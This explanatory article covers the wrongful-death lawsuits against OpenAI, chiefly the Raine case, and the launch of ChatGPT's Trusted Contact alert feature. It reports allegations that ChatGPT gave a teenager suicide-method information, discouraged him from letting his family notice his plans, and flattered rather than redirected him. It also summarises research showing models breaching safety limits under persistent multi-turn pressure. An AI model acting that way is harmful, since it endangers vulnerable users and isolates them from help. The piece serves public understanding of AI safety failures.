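# How wrongful-death lawsuits and public pressure led to ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature

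## What happened between the first lawsuit and the launch of Trusted Contact?

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People use it for homework, office work and programming, but they also talk to it about personal problems. NPR estimated from OpenAI's data that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm with it (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026).

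OpenAI announced Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. The opt-in feature lets an adult user name one other adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept the role before ChatGPT can notify them. If automated systems and then trained reviewers conclude that the user may have discussed self-harm in a way that points to a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice asking them to check in with the user. The notice gives the general reason but includes no text from the chat.

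OpenAI launched Trusted Contact a little over eight months after Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT caused the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Many other families and individuals have sued since, and so have nine US states.

### How ChatGPT produces a reply

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers OpenAI set by training it on enormous amounts of text. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this for each token in the reply.

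The input includes the user's latest message, OpenAI's standing instructions, the earlier messages and replies in the same chat, and sometimes notes saved from previous chats. The model's internal numbers don't change during the chat, so anything ChatGPT seems to remember from an hour ago comes from earlier text that is still in the input. After several hundred messages, the user and ChatGPT have written most of that input. These long conversations are important to the lawsuits, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in them.

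A safeguard here is any measure meant to stop ChatGPT from making a crisis worse. The first one a user encounters comes from safety training, which changes the model itself. After the initial training on general text, OpenAI trains the model further to make some kinds of reply more likely and others less likely. OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line. This training creates a strong tendency, not a coded ban on particular sentences, and the same message can get a different reply when different text comes before it.

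A classifier is an automated system, separate from the one that writes replies, that labels text by risk. It typically scores how likely a message or a whole conversation is to belong to a category such as self-harm. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the company, the system may automatically block a reply or take some other action. In a hypothetical case where the threshold is 0.8, a dangerous reply that scores 0.7 gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch it, but would also block more replies to novelists and psychology students. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that some content had escaped blocking, usually because a classifier had underrated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

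In August 2025, OpenAI said that when a user appeared to be planning to hurt someone else, a person reviewed the case before the company took further action. It also said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. With Trusted Contact, trained staff or contractors review each flagged case before a notice goes out. They can weigh context that an automated score misses, but review takes time, and they see only the cases the automated system flags.

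The self-harm safeguards that OpenAI described as already working in August 2025 all operated inside the chat. ChatGPT could decline a request, show a hotline number or suggest a break, and a classifier could block a reply, but nobody outside the conversation would learn of it. An alert to another person can help someone who ignores hotline numbers, but it also discloses something the user may have told no one else.

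### What the lawsuits claim, in legal terms

A wrongful-death claim is a civil suit in which relatives say the defendant's fault caused a death. They must explain what the fault was, so they combine the claim with others. The Raines' suit brought claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

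Negligence is causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, regardless of how careful the maker was.

A design defect is one form of this. It means the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, so every copy has the problem. In a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), plaintiffs' lawyers cited as examples ChatGPT's stored memory of intimate details, its human-like mannerisms and its sycophancy, meaning a habit of mirroring and affirming whatever the user feels. They also alleged failure to warn, meaning that a seller did not tell users of risks it knew or should have known about.

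The idea of a design defect is hard to apply to language models. When ordinary software does something harmful, an engineer can usually find the code that caused it, but no one at OpenAI wrote the particular reply that a user received. For that reason, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) suggested that the standard analysis may not suit such a product. The plaintiffs respond, in effect, by challenging choices that people at OpenAI did make, such as the memory feature or the amount of testing before release.

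Another dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, because strict liability covers products and not services. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". The nearest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida over another company's chatbot. According to National Law Review, the court treated that chatbot as a product because the allegations focused on specific design features. But this was an early ruling by a single trial court, and it does not bind a judge in California. A later National Law Review article called OpenAI's framing "dispositive" if a court accepts it. That seems right for strict liability but too strong for the suits as a whole, because negligence claims can also apply to services and would remain.

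Most of these claims seek money (damages). Injunctive relief is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It is the legal remedy closest to a change in ChatGPT's design, because a judge could in principle order a company to add a safeguard.

All of these claims first appear in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit and gives the plaintiff's untested account. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that the law offers no remedy even if every allegation is true. The judge assumes the allegations are true when deciding that request, so a plaintiff who gets past this stage still hasn't proved any of them. The two sides test the allegations in discovery, when each must hand over documents and answer questions, and then at trial, though a settlement can end a case before either. Even when a complaint quotes real chat messages, the plaintiff's lawyers chose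 which ones to include, and the defendant may have others that change how the quoted ones should be understood.

### Timeline

- April 2025: Adam Raine dies, aged 16.
- 26 August 2025: Matthew and Maria Raine sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. On the same day OpenAI publishes *Helping people when they need it most*.
- September 2025: OpenAI introduces parental controls. Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive notifications about the teenager's well-being, as BetaNews reported in *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*. These notices are the parental alerts on which OpenAI later built Trusted Contact.
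- 6 November 2025: Two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, file seven more suits in California. Fortune (2025) reported that they concern six adults and one teenager, and that four of the seven had died.
- 3 February 2026: Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court orders the coordination of twelve suits, the Raines' among them, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431.
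- 7 May 2026: OpenAI launches Trusted Contact.
- June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI.
- August 2026: Judge Ethan Schulman, now in charge of the coordinated suits, approves a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).
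- 14 October 2026: The attorneys general of eight states file separate suits. Lawyers for private individuals file four more in San Francisco on the same day, as Bernard and Hendrix recount in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).
- 1 December 2026: The coordinated suits number 33, and the parties still disagree over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

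The coordinated proceeding that began in February 2026 uses a California procedure for putting similar suits from several counties before one judge. The twelve original suits came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties. Unlike in a class action, each suit remains a separate case with its own plaintiffs and facts.

Most of the lawsuits concern GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model. OpenAI made the newer GPT-5 the default in August 2025, the month the Raines sued. By the time OpenAI added Trusted Contact in May 2026, ChatGPT was already a different system from the one most of the complaints describe, and OpenAI had been changing its other safeguards.

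### Did the pressure cause the feature?

The lawsuits may have led to Trusted Contact, but OpenAI had put the basic idea in writing by the day the Raines sued. In its post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering letting people opt in to having ChatGPT contact a designated person "on their behalf in severe cases". The seven November suits, most of them about adults, came more than two months later, so they cannot be the source of the opt-in idea, though they could have affected whether and when OpenAI acted on it. The coordination order dealt with the management of the suits and required no change to ChatGPT.

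The feature's design is harder to explain by the first lawsuit, because Adam Raine was 16 and could not have used Trusted Contact. In the same August post, OpenAI had said it was exploring a trusted emergency contact for teenagers too, with parental oversight. But the feature it launched in May was for adults only, and teenagers had parental alerts through linked accounts instead. Even an adult in crisis can benefit from Trusted Contact only if they have already opted in. Did the lawsuits and public pressure cause OpenAI to build the feature, and did they also cause it to limit the feature to adults who opt in?

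## What did Adam Raine's parents allege, and how did OpenAI answer?

Matthew and Maria Raine searched Adam's devices after his death and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), which the family's lawyers filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025 as case CGC-25-628528, is based mainly on those chat logs. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, and up to 20 employees and investors whose names the family did not yet know. The court later made the case part of the coordinated proceeding. The family's account is still untested, and OpenAI draws very different conclusions from the same logs.

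### From homework help to Adam's death

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. In October he used it to study California's driving rules. He also asked about universities and how to become a doctor. In late autumn he started to write about loneliness, anxiety and feeling nothing after his dog and grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to keep talking. His parents' lawyers fault it for not suggesting a mental health professional at that point.

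In December Adam told ChatGPT that he sometimes found the thought of suicide calming. ChatGPT replied sympathetically and described this as a common way of regaining a sense of control. By January 2025, the family alleges, it was giving him information about suicide methods. It sometimes added crisis resources but kept answering when he asked for more. By March he averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. In March and April he uploaded photographs of self-harm injuries. ChatGPT suggested medical attention in reply to one of them, and the conversation continued.

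When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". In late March he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The family believes this shows that Adam was asking for someone to step in and that ChatGPT steered him away from the people who could.

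Shortly before Adam died, ChatGPT offered to help him write a note to his parents. The lawyers date this offer to five days before his death in one paragraph and to the day before in another. Early on 11 April he sent a photograph of his preparations. ChatGPT gave technical comments on it and offered to talk. His mother found him a few hours later.

### The seven claims and the design they blame

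The Raines brought seven causes of action, meaning separate legal grounds for suing:

1. Strict product liability for a design defect.
2. Strict product liability for failure to warn.
3. Negligent design.
4. Negligent failure to warn.
5. Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
6. Wrongful death, for the parents' own losses.
7. A survival action, in which the parents pursue the claims Adam could have brought himself had he lived, including for his suffering before death.

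The Raines argue that ChatGPT's design was defective under both of California's tests. A product fails the first test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the Raines argue that no ordinary consumer would expect a chatbot to become a minor's confidant and then give him self-harm instructions. A product fails the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, and here they argue that OpenAI already used safer designs elsewhere in ChatGPT. They also allege under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI broke the state's criminal law against encouraging suicide and its rules against practising psychology without a licence.

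Adam's parents blame the design of GPT-4o, particularly its agreeableness, its memory and its human-like manner, which included phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you". OpenAI turned the memory feature on by default, and Adam left it on. The parents' lawyers say that together these features replaced Adam's human relationships with an always-available confidant, and that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

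As evidence that GPT-4o was too agreeable, the lawyers quote OpenAI's concession that it "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update that it released in late April 2025, after Adam had died, and soon withdrew. The concession shows that OpenAI could make GPT-4o too agreeable without meaning to, but it doesn't establish how agreeable the version Adam used was.

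The family also alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). According to press reports that the family's lawyers cite, OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the family's legal team said it expected to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release and that Sutskever quit over it. The timing of his resignation doesn't prove why he left, so this part of the case depends heavily on the evidence that emerges in discovery. OpenAI says GPT-4o passed mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies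 allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

### The flagged messages

The allegations closest to Trusted Contact concern what OpenAI's own software detected. The family says that OpenAI's moderation system, a set of classifiers, scored every message and image for self-harm and other risks. For the period up to 11 April 2025, Edelson PC gave these figures:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
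- The system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of those, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 scored above 90%.
- Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- The system recognised injuries in the photographs from March and early April, but it gave the final photograph a self-harm score of 0%.
- ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

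The Raines' lawyers wrote that no safety device ever ended a conversation with Adam, notified his parents or required ChatGPT to redirect him to human help.

If the figures are right, a company that sent only messages scoring above 90% to human review would still have had 23 to review. The image's score of 0% suggests another weakness, which is that software judging an image by itself can miss what months of earlier conversation would make obvious. The lawyers allege that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations for signs of crisis. They wrote that this analysis "would have revealed" warning signs in Adam's chats, not that OpenAI had seen them.

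It's also unclear where the scores came from. The lawyers say OpenAI's systems recorded them in real time, but they filed the complaint before discovery and didn't explain how they had obtained OpenAI's internal records. The tool they cite, OpenAI's Moderation API, is available to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run Adam's messages through it after his death. That would still be useful evidence that OpenAI had software capable of spotting the danger, but it wouldn't prove that anything at OpenAI had flagged the messages while he was alive, which matters a great deal for a claim that the company knew.

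The family argues that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about suicide, since it can block requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. Their lawyers note that ChatGPT refuses to provide the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, because the book is under copyright. ChatGPT also refused Adam's request for an image of a famous public figure, citing its content policy.

This argument holds for refusals, but the lawyers also apply it to ending conversations, which their examples don't support. ChatGPT declined Adam's image request and then offered to help with something else. Neither example involves telling a third person anything.

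According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut off users who discuss suicide, because they find being cut off jarring. ChatGPT was supposed to keep talking and point them to helplines. An alert to someone outside the chat fits that approach, since ChatGPT can keep talking while another person is notified, but that doesn't mean an alert would have reached Adam's parents.

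### What the family asked the court to order

Besides damages, the Raines asked for an injunction requiring OpenAI to do eight things:

| Order sought | Does it concern parents, age checks or notification? |
|---|---|
| Verify the age of all ChatGPT users | Yes, age checks |
| Require parental consent and provide parental controls for all minors | Yes, parents |
| End a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of self-harm or suicide | No |
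| Report to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Yes, parents and notification |
| Build in refusals on suicide methods that users cannot get around | No |
| Display clear warnings about psychological dependency | No |
| Stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures | No, though it concerns minors |
| Submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor | No |

In the complaint, the family also asked for OpenAI to delete models and training data built from minors' conversations obtained without appropriate safeguards, and to keep auditable records of where its data came from (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

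Of the measures listed in the lawsuit, reporting to parents most resembles Trusted Contact, but it differs considerably. It would be mandatory, cover only minors, and go to a parent whether or not the teenager agreed. Nothing on the list would have OpenAI notify anyone about an adult.

The Raines requested the injunction only under the Unfair Competition Law. That law covers business practices in general, so the request doesn't depend on the court accepting that ChatGPT is a product.

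### What the amended complaint added

On 22 October 2025 the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint*. It added an allegation that, before Adam died, OpenAI twice weakened the self-harm rules in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

The parents' allegations start from guidelines that OpenAI published in 2022. These required ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". Inappropriate content included self-harm, which OpenAI defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm".

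On 8 May 2024, five days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the first Model Spec. On mental health, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to let users "feel heard and understood", suggest that they look for support, and give crisis resources. ChatGPT also "should not change or quit the conversation".

The second change came on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam's death. In the new version, OpenAI covered self-harm in a section called "Take extra care in risky situations" rather than in the section on disallowed content. There, it told the model to try to prevent imminent real-world harm. The instruction about staying in the conversation became "should never change or quit".

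The Raines' lawyers conclude that OpenAI replaced a clear ban with a policy of keeping users engaged. OpenAI's documents support part of this. They include an instruction not to quit the conversation, which rules out the automatic ending that the family wants. But the lawyers read the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, and the quoted text is narrower. Someone who says they feel suicidal isn't asking for content that promotes self-harm. OpenAI also says it has trained its models to give supportive replies since early 2023, more than a year before the lawyers say flat refusals ended.

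The February change also looks less drastic when read in full. In *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary of the amended complaint, the family's side said that OpenAI had downgraded its ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care. But in the complaint, they acknowledge that the February text still said ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If ChatGPT told Adam how to harm himself, it was breaking that rule. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI knew the rule would be ineffective, because it had also told the model to keep talking and its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

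According to the summary, Adam had a few dozen chats a day in January, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. In March he had 200 a day, 11% of which contained such language, and in April he had 300 a day and the share was 17%. The timing of this steep rise doesn't show that the February rule change caused it. By the family's own account, ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with Adam in January. A person whose condition is getting worse might also write more, and more darkly, under any rules.

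These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier count of flags. Seventeen per cent of 300 is 51 a day, or more than 350 a week, but according to the complaint, the moderation system was flagging just over 20 messages a week by April. Perhaps he reached 300 only on his busiest days, or the lawyers counted self-harm language much more broadly than the classifier did. The classifier may also have missed most of that language, which would strengthen the family's case on design but weaken the suggestion that OpenAI knew the full extent of the problem.

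The amendment changed the family's claim from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME. Intent is harder to prove than carelessness. The published rules show that OpenAI chose its wording deliberately, but the family still needs evidence of why.

In the amended complaint, the family's lawyers also dismissed what OpenAI had done since the first filing. They called the new parental controls cosmetic because parents have to find them and turn them on, and they cited a Washington Post reporter who got around them in minutes. They overstated their case by writing that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses self-harm. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the controls do include parental alerts. The lawyers could more fairly have objected that the alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts.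 The family kept the same eight requests for court orders, so they still did not ask for an alert system for adults, even though OpenAI had publicly raised the idea of contacting a designated person.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. OpenAI and Altman entered a general denial and raised defences including lack of causation, misuse and comparative fault, according to Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. Comparative fault means that someone else, here possibly Adam himself, bears some or all of the responsibility.

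OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that Adam's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said he had told ChatGPT that he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it. The family's own complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The family claims that GPT-4o's design was a "substantial factor" in his death, which allows for other causes, and that OpenAI should have foreseen that vulnerable teenagers would use ChatGPT in a crisis. Adam's earlier risk factors therefore don't defeat the claim by themselves, but they make it harder to prove that he would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently.

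OpenAI's best-known argument is that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* says this happened over roughly nine months of use, while the complaint describes seven months of regular use. The family replies that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned help but then kept talking, and often gave no warning at all, even in a first exchange. According to a second-hand account in Briefly's *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*, the family says ChatGPT gave the 988 crisis line in only 20% of the interactions in which it used the word "suicide".

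Both sides' numbers could be true. A hundred referrals is a lot, but it is far fewer than the 1,275 mentions of suicide, and a referral does limited good if the same conversation also supplies instructions. All of the referrals also went to Adam, which is another problem for OpenAI. Insurance Journal reported that, in the same filing, OpenAI said he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored his cries for help. OpenAI uses this statement to point to causes outside ChatGPT, but the statement also suggests that telling him again to talk to someone was unlikely to be enough. The family disputes that he had nowhere else to turn, alleging that ChatGPT drew him away from relatives he felt close to.

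OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited asking for advice about self-harm or getting around safeguards. OpenAI said that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company also cited a clause against treating ChatGPT's output as the only source of truth.

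Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called OpenAI's filing "disturbing". He objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it had programmed the chatbot to act, Claims Journal reported. The family has the stronger argument on foreseeability, because OpenAI trained its models for conversations about suicide and so plainly expected users to have them. The parental consent rule is also a weak defence if, as the family alleges, ChatGPT's memory held Adam's age and the company did nothing to check for consent. OpenAI's argument that Adam evaded its safeguards is stronger, but it depends on how he got each answer, which can't be determined without the full transcripts.

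OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had used selected portions of Raine's chats that needed more context. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, which keeps them from the public. In an update on 17 December, it said that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed. The family was apparently willing to let the public read much more of the record, including material that OpenAI considers helpful to its defence.

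Finally, OpenAI invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. This defence fits a site that hosts users' posts better than it fits ChatGPT, because OpenAI's own model produced the replies that the family objects to.

### What both sides accept

A general denial contests the whole complaint, so OpenAI formally admitted none of it. In practice the two sides' statements overlap on several facts:

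- Adam used ChatGPT for months, discussed suicide with it, and died by suicide in April 2025 at the age of 16.
- He told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it.
- ChatGPT pointed him towards help on some occasions.
- ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Both sides also seem to agree that the quoted messages are real. OpenAI publicly objected only that the family had quoted them selectively. OpenAI disputes that it is to blame, but its own account of its safeguards in August 2025 is consistent with the allegation that it alerted nobody.

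## Why do ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in long conversations?

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It gave a partial explanation, that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

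In the same post, OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers had sometimes underrated the severity of content, though it didn't connect this to safeguards weakening in long conversations. A classifier can make that mistake as easily in a short chat as in a long one. But the two problems are worse together, because classifiers are supposed to block the bad replies that safety training fails to prevent.

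OpenAI worded this cautiously, but it conceded that it already knew about the weakness, which it had "learned over time", and it described the weakness as a property of its own system rather than of unusual users. It didn't say how many messages make a conversation long, how often the safeguards fail, or when it learned of the problem. That date matters for the failure-to-warn claims. OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming any, and it accepted no liability.

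The admission also doesn't settle what happened to Adam Raine. His family says ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. If that's right, the length of the conversation can't explain those failures.

### Likely causes

"Degrade" is a slightly misleading word, because the model stays the same during a chat. The input gets longer, and safety training can have a weaker effect on the next reply when the input is very long. OpenAI didn't explain why, but there are several plausible causes, and more than one could contribute.

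**Training and testing on short exchanges.** *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) describes most safety training as using examples with roughly one harmful request and one good answer. A model trained this way gets a lot of practice at answering an alarming first message, but little at answering one that follows 400 friendly messages. The paper also notes that even tests with several turns typically stop after three to ten, so a developer could see excellent scores and miss a problem that starts later.

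Early warning signs can lose influence as a conversation grows. For each new token, the model calculates how much weight to put on each part of the earlier text. When a user mentions suicide in the third message, there is little other text to weigh at first, but by the 300th message the model is also weighing everything written since. It can still put a lot of weight on the early mention, but nothing guarantees that it will. The input also has a length limit, and once a chat exceeds it, the software has to drop or shorten some of the text.

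ChatGPT tends to continue the tone already set in a conversation. After hundreds of replies in the voice of a warm, agreeable confidant, another reply in that voice is more likely than a sudden refusal. Likewise, once ChatGPT has answered a question it should have declined, that answer becomes part of the input for every later reply and makes similar answers more likely.

**Risk can be spread over several chats.** Someone might describe their despair on Monday and ask an innocent-sounding factual question in a new chat on Thursday. Unless ChatGPT's memory feature carries over the relevant part of Monday's chat, the model can't connect the two. The user gets the same bad answer as when safeguards weaken, but the cause is missing information.

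### What researchers have measured

Salmani and Lewis measured the decline directly. They tested three openly available models, one each from OpenAI, Meta and Google, on two fixed harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. Neither request was about suicide. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pushing for an answer, and a separate classifier, Llama Guard, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

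For short conversations they generated two alternative replies and two alternative follow-ups at every step, which gave 2,048 different paths per run, and they did ten runs for each model and request. For long conversations that would have been impossibly expensive, so they sampled 2,500 single conversations for each model and request. These are the shares of replies that the classifier labelled safe:

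| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

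Most of the fall happens by the sixth reply, when the chat is still short enough for the opening request to remain prominent. This is evidence against fading early signals as the main cause in this experiment, and it fits better with persistence and accumulated concessions. Another finding also fits that explanation better. As the conversations went on, the classifier generally labeled the simulated user's messages as safer, while the model's replies kept getting worse. If the model were responding only to the latest message, its replies should have improved too. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message that looks harmless to a classifier can still serve the user's original aim.

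The experiment is limited evidence about ChatGPT. The models are much smaller than the ones OpenAI runs for the public, there were only two requests, and no human checked the classifier's labels. The simulated user also applied constant pressure in every conversation, unlike a lonely person talking about their day for three hours, so the results don't show what length does by itself.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, 2026) tested three leading models in long mental health conversations. The models crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the simulated pressure followed a fixed progression, and after 4.64 when it adapted to their replies. The most common breach was a definite or "zero-risk" promise, which is much milder than instructions for self-harm. Cheng argues that the models drift because they try to offer comfort and empathy. The Raines make a similar complaint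 about GPT-4o's agreeableness, though Cheng's figures can't show that the same thing happened to Adam.

A model can also fail by withdrawing from a user at risk. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and Paeth, 2025) found that OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicide risk. This goes against clinical best practice and could leave someone feeling dismissed. A developer who fixes drift only by making the model refuse more as the chat gets darker could make this problem worse.

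Researchers have good evidence that a model whose first reply is safe may no longer respond safely by its tenth, at least under pressure. Why this happens is still mostly conjecture. The longest conversations in these experiments had about 50 replies from the model, far fewer than the exchanges described in the lawsuits.

### Why length matters even without weakening

Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because they give more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each message has an independent 0.1% chance of getting a bad reply. The chance of at least one bad reply in 500 messages is then about 39% (1 − 0.999^500). The Raines allege 650 messages a day. If about half were Adam's, he would have sent 500 in about a day and a half.

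The chances of a bad reply aren't really independent from one message to the next, though. A question about suicide carries much more risk than one about geometry, which carries almost none. A bad reply stays in the input and makes another more likely. A user who is refused may also rephrase the request until ChatGPT complies.

These effects can raise or lower the chance of at least one bad reply. If the risk climbs steadily from 0.1% at the first message to 1% at the 500th, that chance is about 94%, compared with 39% if the risk stays at 0.1%. Clustering lowers the chance by concentrating bad replies in fewer conversations. Suppose there are 500 bad replies across 1,000 conversations of 500 messages each. If the bad replies are independent, about 390 conversations contain at least one. If they come in runs of ten, at most 50 conversations contain any, but each of those users receives at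 least ten. A company that looks only at the average failure rate would not see the difference, even though a small number of people have a much worse experience in the second case.

### OpenAI's repairs and its test results

One early fix was to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before replying. OpenAI announced this in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), a week after the Raines sued, and was testing it by the end of September. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch happens message by message and is temporary. The new model still receives the earlier chat as input, so it may carry over some of the tone and concessions that caused the trouble. The system also has to detect that a message is sensitive before it can switch.

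On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 itself. It reported the results later that month in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

- On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders scored the new version as 91% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The previous version of GPT-5 scored 77%.
- Mental health experts who compared 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o.
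- In real use, OpenAI estimated that the rate of responses falling short of its standards on self-harm and suicide had dropped by 65%.
- In long conversations, it estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability".

The last figure is the most relevant to the August admission. OpenAI measured it on a new set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios and chosen because they were especially likely to cause failures. This makes 95% more impressive than the same score on ordinary chats. But OpenAI didn't explain whether it meant 95% of replies or 95% of conversations, and the difference is large. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of failing, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one failure.

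The standard for a good reply is also somewhat unclear. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Some of the October gains also look less solid in OpenAI's later figures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the share of acceptable replies to users expressing an intent to harm themselves rose from 87.4% for the August version of GPT-5 to 93.3% for the October version. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's test results.) About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) listed both versions at 89.3% in that category. OpenAI may have changed the test or the automated graders in between. The later addendum still showed an improvement on requests for self-harm instructions, from 85.8% for the August version to 94.3% for the October one.

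In the November document, OpenAI also explained that the tests are typically very long conversations in which earlier turns already contain bad replies from older models. They therefore test fairly directly whether the model being evaluated will continue a bad pattern or recover from it.

#### The update of 14 May 2026

A week after launching Trusted Contact, OpenAI announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when judging a later request that would look ordinary on its own. To deal with risk spread over several chats, it had also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

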